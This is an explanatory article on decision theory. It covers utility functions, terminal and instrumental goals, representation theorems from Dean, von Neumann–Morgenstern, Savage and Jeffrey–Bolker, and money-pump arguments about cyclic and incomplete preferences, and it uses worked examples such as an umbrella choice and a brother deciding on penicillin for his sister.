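# Utility functions, and whether an agent's terminal goal influences what it does

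## What do "utility function", "terminal goal" and "causal influence" mean?

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anything that chooses, usually a person but sometimes a firm, an animal or a computer program. Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, combines these numbers with probabilities to rank actions whose results are uncertain.

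People often read the utility function as the agent's terminal goal, something the agent wants for its own sake and acts to bring about. This reading adds the causal claim that the goal makes a difference to what the agent does. That claim could be false of a particular agent. For example, a man may say he works long hours for his children's sake, even though he would work the same hours if he had no children.

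### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent ranks X above Y or finds them equally good. The full set of these comparisons is the agent's preference relation. Economists once explained an agent's ranking by the amount of pleasure each option would yield, which they called "utility". In the early 1900s, the economist Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody had an accurate way to measure this amount, and the ranking itself became the basic notion.

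In the modern sense, a utility function represents an agent's ranking of outcomes with numbers. Outcome A gets a higher number than outcome B exactly when the agent prefers A to B. The agent doesn't have to be selfish or enjoy what it prefers. A parent who would rather die than lose a child has a utility function too, if the parent's preferences are orderly enough. Representation theorems state how orderly they must be.

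Numbers become useful when results are uncertain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* takes the case of a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are the two actions. There are three outcomes: dry but burdened with an umbrella (utility 5), wet (utility 0), and dry with free hands (utility 10). The chance of rain is 0.6. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, weighted by their probabilities:

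EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

Taking the umbrella leads to the first outcome for certain, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking the umbrella is the better choice according to the theory.

Now suppose the three utilities are 4, 2 and 8. The outcomes are still in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. For risky choices, utilities must therefore represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. Decision theorists measure these differences by asking how an agent ranks lotteries, which are options that yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability.

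A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation it can face. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 10 × (1 − p) on the first set of utilities, so the best policy is to carry the umbrella whenever p is above one half. On the second set, the same calculation gives a cut-off of two thirds.

### Means and ends

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, tries in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* to separate two kinds of wanting for which English uses the same verb. An instrumental value is desirable only for its expected consequences, while a terminal value is desirable without regard to further consequences. In his example, a man wants to give his sister penicillin for her pneumonia because he wants her to live. Giving her penicillin is an instrumental value, and her survival is a terminal value.

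He then gives a counterexample. The man would not save the sister if doing so would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. By the verbal definition, her life would then be only a means, which is plainly wrong.

So Yudkowsky drops the English and writes down a decision system with four parts:

- a list of outcomes: the sister lives, the sister dies;
- a list of actions: give penicillin, do not give it;
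- a utility function: 1 if she lives, 0 if she dies;
- a conditional probability function, which states how likely each outcome is after each action: she lives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she does not.

The system computes the expected utility of each action, 0.9 for penicillin and 0.3 for no penicillin, and picks the action with the higher number. Utilities belong to outcomes, while expected utilities belong to actions. They are different kinds of quantity, and Yudkowsky thinks that confusing them causes a good deal of bad philosophy. For example, suppose a mother dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. She ranked that action highest by expected utility, but the ranking alone doesn't show which outcome she valued. The obvious candidate is her son's survival. Someone who claims that she was really after her own satisfaction, because she "valued that choice"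 above the others, is confusing the expected utility of her action with the utility of an outcome.

This system also resolves the black hole case. An outcome includes everything that follows from the action, so "she recovers and then the Earth is gone" is a separate outcome with its own number, presumably a very low one. Her survival can still count for its own sake as one term in the total.

The simple system has no instrumental values, because its actions lead straight to outcomes. Instrumental values come back once the model includes intermediate steps. If some state B tends to lead to C however B comes about, a planner who wants C can look for a way to reach B first, which saves a lot of computation. For someone who wants to drive, an open car door is such a state. But the shortcut has limits, and Yudkowsky points out that nobody would open the door by tearing it off with a steam shovel.

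The value of a means therefore moves with beliefs. Suppose the man comes to think that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure. Swapping the two probabilities gives a simple version of the case: penicillin now has an expected utility of 0.3 and withholding it has 0.9. He will fight to keep the drug away from her. The utility of her living is still 1, and the only thing that changed was the conditional probability function. (Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens given a fixed utility function. Real people may well revise their ends when they learn new facts, and the sketch has nothing to say about that.)

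### What it is for a goal to influence an action

In Yudkowsky's system, the utility function helps cause the choice because the system uses it to calculate what to choose. People disagree about whether utilities cause anything in humans and other real agents. Understanding this disagreement requires a definition of influence that doesn't settle it in advance.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* sets out a widely used account of causal influence, in which X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. A falling barometer goes along with a coming storm because air pressure drives both, so turning the dial by hand does nothing to the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses a "do" operator to distinguish setting a reading from observing it. The probability of a storm given that the barometer reads low, P(storm | low), is high, but the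 probability given that someone has set it to low, P(storm | do(low)), is the same as it was before they turned the dial.

Changing X "in the right way" means changing it so that any effect on Y comes only through X. For example, if patients recover because a doctor's attention cheers them up, handing out a drug will be followed by recovery even if the drug does nothing. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore require that an intervention leave the other causes of Y unchanged.

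Applied to goals, this means that an agent's goal influences its action if replacing the goal with a stated alternative, while holding the agent's beliefs, abilities and circumstances fixed, would change the action or, for an agent that acts partly at random, the action's probability. In people, it is hard to change only the goal. Someone who gives up meat after watching a film about slaughterhouses has probably acquired new beliefs along with any new goal, and we can't tell from what he buys which of them changed his diet.

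The question of whether an agent's goal influences what it does is also incomplete unless we specify which goal would replace it. Woodward measures the causal effect of X on Y as the difference between what Y would be under one value of X and what it would be under another, in given background circumstances.

If the man with the penicillin cared only about a debt his sister owes him, which she will repay if she lives but not if she dies, the utilities would still be 1 and 0 and the expected utilities 0.9 and 0.3. He would still give her the penicillin, so compared with that alternative goal, his wish that she live has no influence on whether he injects her. If he instead wanted her to die, he would withhold the drug, so compared with that goal, his wish that she live has total influence.

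Which action one examines matters just as much. After the sister has repaid her debt, the brother who loves her still has a reason to nurse her through a relapse, but the creditor doesn't. The umbrella case shows the same thing with numbers. Swapping the first set of utilities for the second changes what the walker does when the chance of rain is 0.6. At 0.3 both versions of the walker leave the umbrella at home, and at 0.9 both carry it. Someone who tested the swap only on days when rain was very likely would find no influence, even though the two policies differ.

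### Three things that people call "the agent's goal"

The phrase "the agent's goal" has at least three uses, so we have to say which one we mean before we can replace the goal. The penicillin system can illustrate all of them.

A fitted utility function is one that an observer constructs from the agent's choices. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Economists have largely not gone that far, and most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices and is distinct from them. An observer can still fit a function to behaviour without accepting Samuelson's definition, but many functions may fit the same behaviour. Someone who sees only that the system gave penicillin could assign a utility of 1 to the sister's survival,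 to the repayment of a debt, or to the use of penicillin as such. Each of these functions accounts for the choice, and they imply different choices only in other cases, for instance when a better drug arrives.

An encoded goal is one that the agent contains, in a mind or in a program. In the penicillin system, it is the table that lists 1 for life and 0 for death. An agent can encode a goal without using it. Suppose a programmer replaced the last step, which picks the best action, with an instruction to always give penicillin. The table would still be there, but reversing its two numbers would not change what the system does.

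With people, it is less clear what would count as an idle goal. The most widely held account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) is that desiring something means being disposed to take whatever actions you believe are likely to bring it about. On this account, a desire with no tendency to produce action is hardly a desire. Rival accounts tie desire to pleasure, to judgments of what is good, or to a kind of learning from reward. The philosopher Galen Strawson, who defends the pleasure account, thinks we can conceive of creatures that have desires but no disposition to act. If he is right, a mind could have a terminal goal that doesn't influence its actions.

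The nominal goal is the goal that a designer, an observer or the agent itself says the agent has. If someone labelled the penicillin system "saves patients", that would be its nominal goal, whatever the table inside contained. What an agent says about its own goals is only moderately good evidence of what they are. Yudkowsky gives the example of a person who wants to ban guns to reduce crime, and who may need a moment to notice that reducing crime is itself a means to human lives and happiness. He thinks that people in general do not know what their own values are or where they came from, and can find out only through an error-prone process.

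### Derived objectives

A derived objective is an aim that arose because it served another goal. It is dependent if it would change when that goal changed, and detached if it would not. For example, someone who wants to drive to the supermarket to buy chocolate also wants their car keys. If they stop wanting chocolate, they stop wanting the keys too, so wanting the keys is a dependent objective.

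Yudkowsky argues in *Lost Purposes* that in an ideal decision system, subgoals are only by-products of the conditional probability function and have no value once the end is gone. He adds that an agent whose only goal was to spread its genes would still eat, even if it didn't value eating for its own sake, because eating would help it spread them.

He tells a different story about large organisations, in which a worker is paid for each car door he opens because door-openings are easy to count. The worker does not care whether the driver reaches the shop or anyone eats the chocolate. If the customer lost all interest in chocolate, the worker would keep opening doors as long as he was paid. His objective is detached from the customer's goal but still depends on his own wish to be paid, so when we call an objective detached, we have to say what it is detached from.

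These terms let us state the question about terminal goals precisely. Suppose an agent has a nominal goal, and its behaviour seems to aim at some derived objective, such as gaining resources, keeping its options open, or a substitute it learned along the way. If we replaced the nominal goal and held the agent's beliefs and abilities fixed, would the agent act differently, and for which replacements and which actions? It might act the same because the objective depends on the goal but happens to serve the new one equally well, as money serves people with very different plans. It might also act the same because the objective no longer depends on the goal. A short record of behaviour may look identical in the two cases, but only in the first would the agent drop the objective if given a goal that the objective did not serve.

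## When can preferences be represented by a utility function?

We can ask whether an agent would act differently with another utility function only if some utility function describes the agent. Some agents' preferences don't form a consistent ranking, and even a few consistent rankings can't be represented by numbers. When a utility function does exist, the order of its numbers is always meaningful, and sometimes the differences between them are too.

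### Options without risk

Let X ≽ Y mean that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. If X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X, the agent strictly prefers X to Y, written X ≻ Y. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X, the agent is indifferent between them, written X ∼ Y. A utility function u represents the agent's preferences if u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y.

If the agent has finitely many options, a utility function can represent its ranking of them whenever the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X (or both). Transitivity means that if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Any ranking that a utility function represents must meet both conditions, because the ordering of numbers by size is complete and transitive.

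Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization* proves that the two conditions are enough by adding options one at a time. The first option can have any number. Each new option is then placed among the old ones, which already have numbers in the right order. If the agent is indifferent between the new option and an old one, the new option gets the same number. If the agent prefers it to all the old ones, it gets the highest number plus one, and if it is worse than all of them, it gets the lowest number minus one. Otherwise it gets the number halfway between those of the best option below it and the worst option above it. Transitivity ensures that there is a gap between these two numbers, because every option better than the new one is also better than every option worse than it.

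This procedure leaves many choices of numbers open. Dean's example is a man who prefers Jaffa Cakes to Kit Kats and Kit Kats to Lays crisps. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent his ranking, and so do 100, 10 and −100. The utilities 4, 2 and 3 do not, because they put the crisps above the Kit Kat. In general, applying any strictly increasing function to u gives another utility function for the same ranking, and every utility function for that ranking can be obtained this way. Economists call a utility function ordinal when only the order of its numbers has meaning. The man's choices can show that a Kit Kat has a higher utility for him than a packet of crisps, but testing whether it is twice as high would be pointless.

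An observer who wants to fit a utility function to behaviour has to recover the ranking from choices. Suppose the observer knows everything the agent would be willing to pick from every possible menu. Dean proves that a utility function fits this record exactly when two conditions hold:

- If the agent would pick X from a large menu, it would also pick X from any smaller menu that still contains X.
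- If the agent would pick either X or Y from a small menu, and would pick Y from a larger menu that contains both, it would also pick X from the larger one.

Ten options form more than a thousand menus, and twenty form more than a million, so no real observer has the full record. A partial record can satisfy both conditions even when no utility function fits the choices. For example, someone who picks x over y, y over z, and z over x breaks neither condition if the observer sees only those three pairs. Dean gives a stronger condition for partial records, which excludes such cycles. Allowing for indifference causes the opposite problem. If we see one pick per menu and assume only that it is among the agent's best options, a function that gives every option the same number fits any behaviour.

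Completeness is itself a demanding condition. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory: A Formal Philosophical Introduction*, points out that people are often unable to compare two options, or have no need to. Someone may have no view on whether a career in law would be better than one in music. No single utility function can represent this, because it assigns a number to each option, and one of any two numbers is at least as large as the other. But a set of functions can represent it, if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when every function in the set does. If the functions disagree about law and music, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Such an agent has no single utility function that we could call its goal.

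### Orderly rankings that have no utility function

Dean's procedure also works for an infinite list of options. Each option gets its number at some finite step and keeps it, and there is always another number between any two. But some sets of options, such as the real numbers, are too large to list. A ranking of such a set can be complete and transitive and still have no utility function.

Suppose a man ranks treatments for his sister. Each option is a pair of real numbers (a, b), where a is her lifespan in years and b is the money he will have left in pounds. He prefers the option with the larger a, and if these are equal, the one with the larger b. This ranking is called lexicographic because it works like the order of words in a dictionary.

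Dean, in *Utility Maximization 2*, gives a short proof that no real-valued function represents such a ranking:

1. Suppose that u does represent it. For every lifespan a, the man prefers (a, 2) to (a, 1), so u(a, 2) > u(a, 1). Each lifespan therefore has its own interval of numbers, from u(a, 1) to u(a, 2).
2. If a′ is a longer lifespan than a, he prefers (a′, 1) to (a, 2), so u(a′, 1) > u(a, 2). The interval for a′ lies wholly above the interval for a, and no two intervals overlap.
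3. Every interval contains a rational number, which is a number that one can write as a fraction. Since the intervals don't overlap, different lifespans have different rational numbers.
4. There would then be a separate rational number for every lifespan. But mathematicians can list all the rational numbers, and no list contains all the real numbers between even the shortest and longest human lives. So u cannot exist.

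Textbooks have misstated the conditions under which a utility function exists. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, cites a claim by the finance scholars Fama and Miller that completeness and transitivity are sufficient when real numbers describe the options. Varma says these conditions are insufficient even when there is only one good.

*Utility Theory for Decision Making* (Fishburn, 1970) gives the missing condition. A complete and transitive ranking has a utility function exactly when there is a list of options, possibly infinite, such that whenever X ≻ Y, some option Z on the list satisfies X ≽ Z ≽ Y. The brother's list would need a different option between (a, 1) and (a, 2) for every lifespan a, and there are too many lifespans to list.

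This condition is exact but hard to check. The economist Gerard Debreu worked with a more intuitive one, continuity. A ranking is continuous if, whenever two sequences approach X and Y and Xₙ ≽ Yₙ at every step, X ≽ Y. In other words, if X is strictly better than Y, then every option close enough to X is also strictly better than Y, and X is strictly better than every option close enough to Y. According to Debreu's theorem, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of bundles of goods, or of other points in ordinary n-dimensional space, has a continuous utility function. Conversely, any ranking with a continuous utility function is continuous.

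Dean's proof of a simple version of the theorem begins with the points whose coordinates are all rational. These points can be listed, so the earlier procedure assigns them numbers, and they lie arbitrarily close to every option. Each option then gets the smallest number at least as large as that of every listed point it matches or beats. If X ≻ Y, continuity ensures that there are listed points strictly between them, so X gets a higher number than Y.

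The brother's ranking is not continuous. He prefers ten years and a day with no money left to ten years with £1,000 left. He would still prefer the longer life if the extra time were only an hour, a second or a millionth of a second. As the extra time shrinks, these options approach ten years with no money left, which he likes less than ten years with £1,000.

Continuity isn't necessary if we allow utility functions with jumps. Suppose a debtor needs £100 and has no use for a smaller sum or for any money beyond £100. The debtor's ranking is discontinuous, but we can represent it by assigning 1 to any sum of at least £100 and 0 to any smaller sum.

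The brother's case probably shouldn't much worry anyone who wants to describe a real agent. If lifespans come in whole days and money comes in whole pence, he has finitely many options and therefore has a utility function, one in which a single day counts for more than all the money he could save. The problem arises only when the theory includes differences too small for anyone to act on. Still, his case shows that preferences can be consistent without being representable by a utility function.

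### Lotteries with known probabilities

An ordinal function can't settle a risky choice, as the umbrella case showed. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern found the conditions under which an agent's ranking of lotteries fixes the distances as well. Let ap + (1 − a)r stand for the lottery that yields lottery p with probability a and lottery r otherwise. There are four axioms:

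- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so p ≽ q or q ≽ p.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r.
- Continuity: if p ≻ q ≻ r, there are probabilities a and b strictly between 0 and 1 such that ap + (1 − a)r ≻ q ≻ bp + (1 − b)r. In words, a small enough chance of the bad lottery r doesn't spoil p, and a small enough chance of the good lottery p doesn't rescue r.
- Independence: for any lottery r and any a above 0 and up to 1, p ≽ q exactly when ap + (1 − a)r ≽ aq + (1 − a)r. In words, mixing the same third lottery into both options in the same proportion leaves their ranking unchanged.

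MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* illustrates independence with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, you get p or q, whichever you chose, and if it lands tails you get r regardless. Under the axiom, your choice between p and q is the same as it would be without the coin. (Philosophers and economists dispute whether a rational agent has to satisfy this or any of the other axioms.)

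The notation also treats a lottery over lotteries as the same thing as a single lottery with the same final probabilities. This assumes that the agent can work out these probabilities and cares only about the outcomes. The model does not fit someone who prefers two draws to one because of the suspense.

An agent whose ranking satisfies the four axioms has a utility function u on outcomes such that, for any lotteries p and q,

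p ≽ q exactly when Σ p(c)u(c) ≥ Σ q(c)u(c),

where p(c) is the probability of outcome c in lottery p. These sums are the expected utilities of the two lotteries. The theorem also holds in the other direction, as Peterson, in *Proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem*, emphasises: an agent who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. The mathematics is about as secure as mathematics gets. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, verified the existence and uniqueness of the function with Lean 4, a program that checks proofs mechanically, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, present another formalization.

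The proof assigns each outcome a utility by comparing it with lotteries between the best outcome and the worst. Suppose A is the best outcome, C is the worst, and B is something in between. Each lottery yields A with probability t and C otherwise, so it is equivalent to C at t = 0 and to A at t = 1. Independence implies that the agent prefers a higher t to a lower one. Continuity implies that for some t the lottery is exactly as good as B, and we define u(B) as that value of t. If it is 0.7, then u(A) = 1, u(B) = 0.7 and u(C) = 0.

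Suppose the agent now chooses between two lotteries. The first yields B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2. The second yields A with probability 0.6 and C with probability 0.4. The agent is indifferent between B and a 0.7 chance of A with C otherwise, so by independence the first lottery is exactly as good as one that replaces B with that chance. That lottery yields A with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and C otherwise. The agent prefers the second lottery because it gives A a higher probability, 0.6.

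The expected utilities are the same two numbers, 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60. On this scale, the expected utility of a lottery is the chance of A that would make a gamble between A and C as good as the lottery. The weighted averaging follows from independence, so it doesn't have to be assumed separately.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the best and worst outcomes was arbitrary. This table shows what happens to the example on two other scales:

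| Scale | A | B | C | 0.8 B, 0.2 C | 0.6 A, 0.4 C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 10u + 5 | 15 | 12 | 5 | 10.6 | 11 |
| √u | 1 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Multiplying u by 10 and adding 5 leaves the second lottery ahead. Taking square roots keeps the order of A, B and C but puts the first lottery ahead, so √u describes an agent with different preferences. Only replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, preserves the ranking of all lotteries. These changes are called positive affine transformations, and a utility function that is unique up to them is called cardinal.

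Temperature works the same way. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of a degree, so it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as hot as 10°C, but one rise in temperature can still be twice as large as another. In the example, the gap between A and B is three sevenths of the gap between B and C on both of the first two scales, but the ratio of u(A) to u(B) falls from about 1.43 to 1.25. Because each person's function can be rescaled, these functions alone can't show whether one person wants something more than another does.

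Because the distances are fixed, the agent trades probabilities at a constant rate. Whatever lottery it started from, this agent would give up seven percentage points of the chance of A for ten more points of B, with the chance of C falling by three. The lines that connect equally good lotteries in a diagram of lotteries over three outcomes are therefore straight and parallel. MIT OpenCourseWare uses this fact to construct the utility function a second time.

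The meaning of the distances between utilities is less clear. Suppose a woman prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £100 or nothing. Her utility function must then satisfy u(50) > ½u(100) + ½u(0), which means that the first £50 adds more utility than the second. She may value the second £50 less, or she may value it just as much and dislike gambling. Bradley reports that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen objected to cardinal utility because it does not separate these two explanations. Its defenders reply that nobody has clearly defined value apart from risk. Bradley thinks no one has completely separated the two components, but he accepts the conceptual point that more than one kind of factor may contribute to a preference. A function fitted to choices between lotteries may thus combine what an agent wants with its attitude to risk.

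### Acts without given probabilities

Most choices don't come with known probabilities the way a bet on a roulette wheel does. The philosopher Frank Ramsey was the first to derive expected utility from axioms about preferences, and in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published the version that most later work builds on. Savage derived an agent's probabilities and utilities together from its preferences over acts.

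Savage's theory has states of the world, consequences, and acts. A state settles every fact that bears on the result, such as whether it rains. A consequence is whatever matters to the agent, such as being dry. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage assumed that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all such assignments, including ones nobody could carry out.

Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle, under which an agent's ranking of two acts must not depend on the outcomes they share. Suppose that act f yields a book if it rains and £10 if it doesn't, while act g yields a mug if it rains and £10 if it doesn't. If the agent prefers f to g, it must still prefer the act that yields the book after we replace the £10 in both acts with a holiday.

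Savage inferred an agent's beliefs from its preferences between bets. If someone would rather win £100 if it rains than win £100 if the home team wins, then that person treats rain as more probable. This test works only if the person prefers to bet on the same event for every pair of prizes in which one is better than the other. Savage also assumed that the agent ranks consequences in the same order in every state it takes seriously, that it isn't indifferent between all acts, and that the world can be divided into events so small that changing the consequence in one of them never reverses a strict preference.

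The last assumption lets us derive numerical probabilities from the agent's comparisons between bets. Suppose the agent considers every sequence of heads and tails equally likely in a long series of coin tosses. If it would rather bet on rain than on heads in one toss, but would rather bet on at least one head in two tosses than on rain, its probability of rain is between ½ and ¾. Comparing rain with bets on longer series can make this range as narrow as we like.

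Savage proved that exactly one probability function P agrees with all the agent's comparisons of events. With these probabilities each act becomes a lottery, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies, and the agent ranks acts by

EU(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s)),

where f(s) is the consequence of act f in state s. As before, u is unique up to positive affine transformations.

But P is unique only if we assume that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Bradley shows that without this assumption, we can choose the probabilities arbitrarily and adjust the utilities to compensate. For example, the walker thinks the chance of rain is 0.6 and assigns utilities of 5 to carrying an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to being dry with free hands. An observer could instead suppose that the walker thinks the chance is 0.2 and has utilities three times as large when it rains and half as large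 when it doesn't. Carrying the umbrella is then worth 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5, and leaving it is worth 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 5 = 4. Both totals are the same as before, as they would be for any other act that depends on the rain. So the observer can't tell from preferences alone whether the walker expects rain or cares more about what happens when it rains.

The assumption is hard to satisfy, as the economist Robert Aumann pointed out in a letter to Savage in 1971. Bradley raises the same kind of objection. He prefers £100 to a case of wine in normal times but would prefer the wine if inflation were high. Redescribing the consequence as "£100 while inflation is low" to avoid this creates another problem, because Savage's agent ranks every assignment of consequences to states. It would have to rank an act that yields £100 while inflation is low in a state where inflation is high. Savage compared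 such impossible acts to construction lines in geometry, which help with a proof without being part of the figure.

### Ranking propositions instead of acts

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker removed the need for impossible acts by dropping the division between states, consequences and acts. In their theory, the agent ranks propositions, such as "it rains" or "I go to the beach", by how much it would like them to be true. An action is a proposition that the agent believes it can make true.

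The value of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, is an average over the ways in which it could be true. If X and Y can't both be true, then

V(X or Y) = [P(X)V(X) + P(Y)V(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose a day at the beach has a desirability of 10 in the sun and 0 in the rain, and the chance of sun if you go is 0.7. Then going to the beach has a desirability of 7. Desirability already takes the weather into account, so it doesn't matter that the value of a day at the beach depends on it.

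The ranking must again be complete, transitive and continuous. The two other main axioms are averaging and impartiality. Under the averaging axiom, if the agent prefers X to Y and they can't both be true, then "X or Y" ranks between them. The impartiality axiom makes it possible to compare probabilities. Suppose that the agent likes X and Y equally, and that Z is better than both and incompatible with both. The agent then ranks "X or Z" and "Y or Z" equally only if X and Y are equally probable. Under the axiom, if the two rank equally for one such Z, they still rank equally when Z is replaced by any other proposition that is incompatible with X and Y.

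Bolker proved that if the agent can always divide a proposition into more specific ones, some probability function P and desirability function V together reproduce such a ranking. These functions are less tightly determined than in Savage's theorem, because more than one P may fit the same ranking.

Suppose the brother assigns his sister's recovery a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, and her death a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1. A proposition that is certain to be true then has a desirability of 0. By Bolker's theorem, we can multiply the probability of each proposition X by 1 + ½V(X) and divide its desirability by the same factor. Her recovery now has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of about 0.67, and her death has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of −2. The average is still 0, since 0.75 × ⅔ − 0.25 × 2 = 0. More specific propositions, such as her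 recovering by Friday, also keep their places in the ranking, provided that none had an original desirability of −2 or lower. Two observers could therefore agree on all of the brother's preferences while one says he considers her recovery as likely as her death and the other says he considers it three times as likely.

According to Bradley, the weaker uniqueness may explain why economists have made little use of the theory, but he thinks the problem can be overcome. One remedy is to ask the agent directly which of two propositions is more probable. Another is to let it rank conditional propositions of the form "if X, then Y" as well.

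Desirability can also be a poor guide to choosing actions. Bradley imagines an expensive restaurant, Chez Posh, where most diners are rich. The proposition that he eats there next week is good news about his finances, so it may have a high desirability, but eating there would make him poorer. Causal decision theorists therefore replace the probability of being rich given that he eats there with the probability that he would be rich if he did. Bolker's theorem shows that V represents the agent's ranking of propositions, but not that the agent should choose the action with the highest V.

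### What it means to rank options "as if"

All the theorems about risk and uncertainty have the same form. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, then there is a utility function, in some cases along with a probability function, such that the agent ranks its options as if it were maximising expected utility. It doesn't follow that the agent calculates anything. In the example with A, B and C, the agent's indifference between B and a 0.7 chance of A came first, and u(B) = 0.7 recorded it. Bradley draws the same conclusion for ordinal utility, where the existence of the function neither explains the agent's preferences nor justifies them. (Whether utilities might still be real causes of choice is a separate dispute.)

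Suppose two machines choose between lotteries over A, B and C whose probabilities are whole percentages. The first stores the utilities 1, 0.7 and 0, calculates the expected utility of each lottery, and picks the lottery with the higher value. The second has a long list of lotteries, which an engineer wrote down in order of preference after watching the first machine. It picks whichever lottery is higher on the list, without storing utilities or doing arithmetic.

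The same utility function represents both machines' preferences. Both choose B over a gamble that gives A with probability 0.6 and C otherwise. If the engineer changes the stored 0.7 to 0.5, the first machine will take the gamble instead. The second machine doesn't store 0.7, so the engineer would have to reorder its list to get the same result.

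## Must a rational agent maximise expected utility, and what would that tell us about it?

The representation theorems do not show whether a rational agent must satisfy their axioms. The best-known argument that it must is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent's preferences lead it to accept but that leave it worse off according to those same preferences. Philosophers use money pumps to argue that violating an axiom is irrational. Some writers on artificial intelligence use them to support a separate prediction, that very capable machines will satisfy the axioms.

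### Cyclic preferences at a penny per trade

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. It starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again and three pence less, and a hundred rounds of this would cost it £3.

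An agent that foresees the trades will avoid this. Suppose it knows that it will get three offers and that trading stops once it refuses one. If it held the carrot, it would pay for the apple. Accepting the carrot when it holds the banana would therefore leave it with the apple, which it likes less than the banana. So it buys the banana, refuses the carrot, and ends up a penny poorer with a fruit it prefers to the one it started with. Reasoning from the last choice back to the first is called backward induction.

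Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, has a pump that works on this agent too, because it puts the charge first. The agent again starts with an apple, and accepting any offer ends the trading:

1. Pay a penny and keep the apple.
2. Swap the apple for a carrot.
3. Swap the apple for a banana.

The agent would accept the third offer if it got that far, because it prefers bananas to apples. The second offer is therefore a choice between a carrot and a banana, and the agent would take the carrot. That makes the first offer a choice between a carrot and an apple that costs a penny. The agent prefers apples to carrots, presumably by more than a penny, so it pays. It could have kept both the apple and the penny by refusing all three offers.

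Older money pumps for agents with foresight relied on the assumption that an agent would still trust itself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid this assumption with a pump in which every choice that is rational by backward induction ends the trading. The three offers above also have this feature. If a small bonus wouldn't change any of the agent's rankings, Gustafsson can lengthen the series until the agent pays more than $1,000,000 at the start.

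One could object that nobody will ever make such offers. Gustafsson replies that whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situations it happens to face, so it is enough that the offers are possible. This is a reasonable answer if we want to know whether the preferences are defective, but it doesn't help us predict what a real agent will be like.

The argument also covers only cycles of strict preference, and transitivity requires more. Gustafsson imagines a coffee drinker who cares only about taste. She can't tell one lump of sugar from two, or two from three, so she is indifferent within each pair, but she can tell one from three and prefers three. Her preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle of strict preferences. Gustafsson's money pump against such preferences assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, so its force depends largely on whether completeness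 can be defended.

### Incomplete preferences

Someone who has no view on whether law would be a better career than music has a preferential gap between the two. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, tells them apart by improving one option slightly. An agent indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar, but an agent with a gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still prefer neither when the egg comes with a dollar.

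Philosophers have long used small improvements of this kind to argue that preferences can be incomplete. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) treat this argument as one of three with the same structure, and derive the exact conditions on rational choice under which such arguments reveal a gap. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice, and that arguably a problem arises only if the agent's ranking is complete.

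The case for completeness is that gaps in an agent's preferences seem to make it exploitable. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A+ to A but can't compare B with either. It starts with A+, and somebody offers it B in exchange. It doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may accept. Then somebody offers it A for B. It doesn't prefer B to A, so it may accept again. If it accepts both trades, it ends up with the egg but without the dollar.

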